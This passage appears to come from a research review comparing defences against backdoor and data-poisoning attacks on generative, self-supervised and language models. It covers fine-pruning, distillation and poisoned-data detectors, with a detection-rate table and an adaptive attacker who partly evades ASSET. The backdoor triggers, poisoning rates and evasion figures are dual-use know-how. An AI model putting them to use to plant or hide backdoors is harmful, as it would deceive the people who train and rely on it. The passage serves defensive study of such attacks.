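Fine-pruning switches off units that clean inputs hardly use, then retrains the model on verified clean data. Mohus and Li conclude that this defence doesn't work for generative models, based partly on a test in which Ding and colleagues pruned the poisoned raindrop remover. The pruned model turned red traffic lights black instead of green, which is still dangerous for drivers, and stronger pruning damaged its ordinary output.

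That network was trained on pairs of pictures with and without raindrops, so it had a correct answer for every training image. This makes it closer to a supervised model than to a GAN that starts from noise. In the backdoored digit GANs, pruning half of one layer spoiled the target picture for three of the four attacks, so the review's conclusion is too broad. Pruning probably works when the backdoor relies on units that the model's normal task mostly doesn't use, and fails when the two share units.

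Two different defences are called distillation. Defensive distillation trains a classifier on another classifier's softened probabilities to resist perturbations, and Mohus and Li reasonably consider it unsuitable for models that don't classify. Distillation to remove a backdoor suits these models much better, because a student model can copy any kind of output. It worked on all four backdoored GANs and partly on deep clustering.

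Whether distillation passes on a backdoor depends more on the training inputs than on the type of output. Even a backdoored GAN generator can serve as the teacher, because random noise almost never contains the trigger. A language model distilled on web text could still inherit a backdoor if the trigger is an ordinary company name, since the text may contain that name.

### Finding the poisoned data

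Activation clustering groups training examples by their activity inside the network, to try to separate the poisoned ones from the rest. When Ding and colleagues tried it against their own attack, each of the two groups contained about half of the poisoned examples on average, which is no better than chance. The method also needed 40 GB of memory for 800 pairs of images, because an image-producing network has much larger internal outputs than a classifier.

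Pan and colleagues tested it and other detectors on supervised models and SimCLR. Beatrix, one of the detectors, compares correlations between internal features. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Supervised, seven attacks | SimCLR, three attacks | SimCLR, CTRL only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 48.9% / 32.0% | 17.8% / 26.1% | 36.8% / 21.3% |
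| Spectral signatures | 51.9% / 3.6% | 0.6% / 5.8% | 1.2% / 1.5% |
| Beatrix | 70.4% / 1.5% | 25.7% / 6.1% | 73.4% / 2.8% |
| ASSET | 95.8% / 1.5% | 95.0% / 0.5% | 97.4% / 0.7% |

Averaged over the three attacks on SimCLR, activation clustering and spectral signatures flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones. Activation clustering usually examines one labelled class at a time, so it cannot be used that way without labels. But the averages exaggerate the problem, because the two visible patches hardly worked on SimCLR and so left little abnormal behaviour to detect. Against CTRL, which did work, Beatrix found about as large a share of the poisoned images as it had in supervised models.

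ASSET, the researchers' own method, needs 1,000 clean images but no labels. It trains a detector to lower a loss on the clean images while raising the same loss on the most suspicious training images. The two effects largely cancel for clean images, while poisoned images end up with a high loss. Removing the flagged images cut CTRL's success rate from 81.4% to 2.5%. ASSET also found over 90% of the poisoned images with each of the other three training methods.

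An attacker who knew every detail of ASSET could evade it much better. In the supervised tests, detection of one patch trigger fell from 99.5% to 60.6%, and the backdoor then worked on 58.3% of images. Training the model to unlearn the flagged images reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3.2% but lowered clean accuracy by about five points. If the attacker prepared the poison with a different network from the defender's, ASSET still found at least 83% of it. Pan and colleagues didn't repeat these tests on self-supervised encoders.

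That study is still the strongest evidence that one filter can work under different training objectives, but it covers only image encoders and classifiers. Perplexity filters miss poisoned text that reads fluently, and filters that look for odd images can't detect associative poisoning, because no single image is odd on its own.

Other defences have been extended between more similar types of model. *UNICORN* (2023) extends a method for recovering triggers from classifiers to an encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor, whose default trigger is a plain white square. The DEFUSE paper describes its method as generalisable, but its tests cover only image and image-text encoders. *Lie Detector* (2025) covers more model types, from supervised classifiers to CLIP and chatbots that accept images. It uses a poisoning rate of 10% unless an attack requires otherwise. That is a thousand times the rate in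 Carlini and Terzis's original backdoor, so tests at that rate can't show whether a detector would catch the small amounts of poison an outsider could realistically plant.
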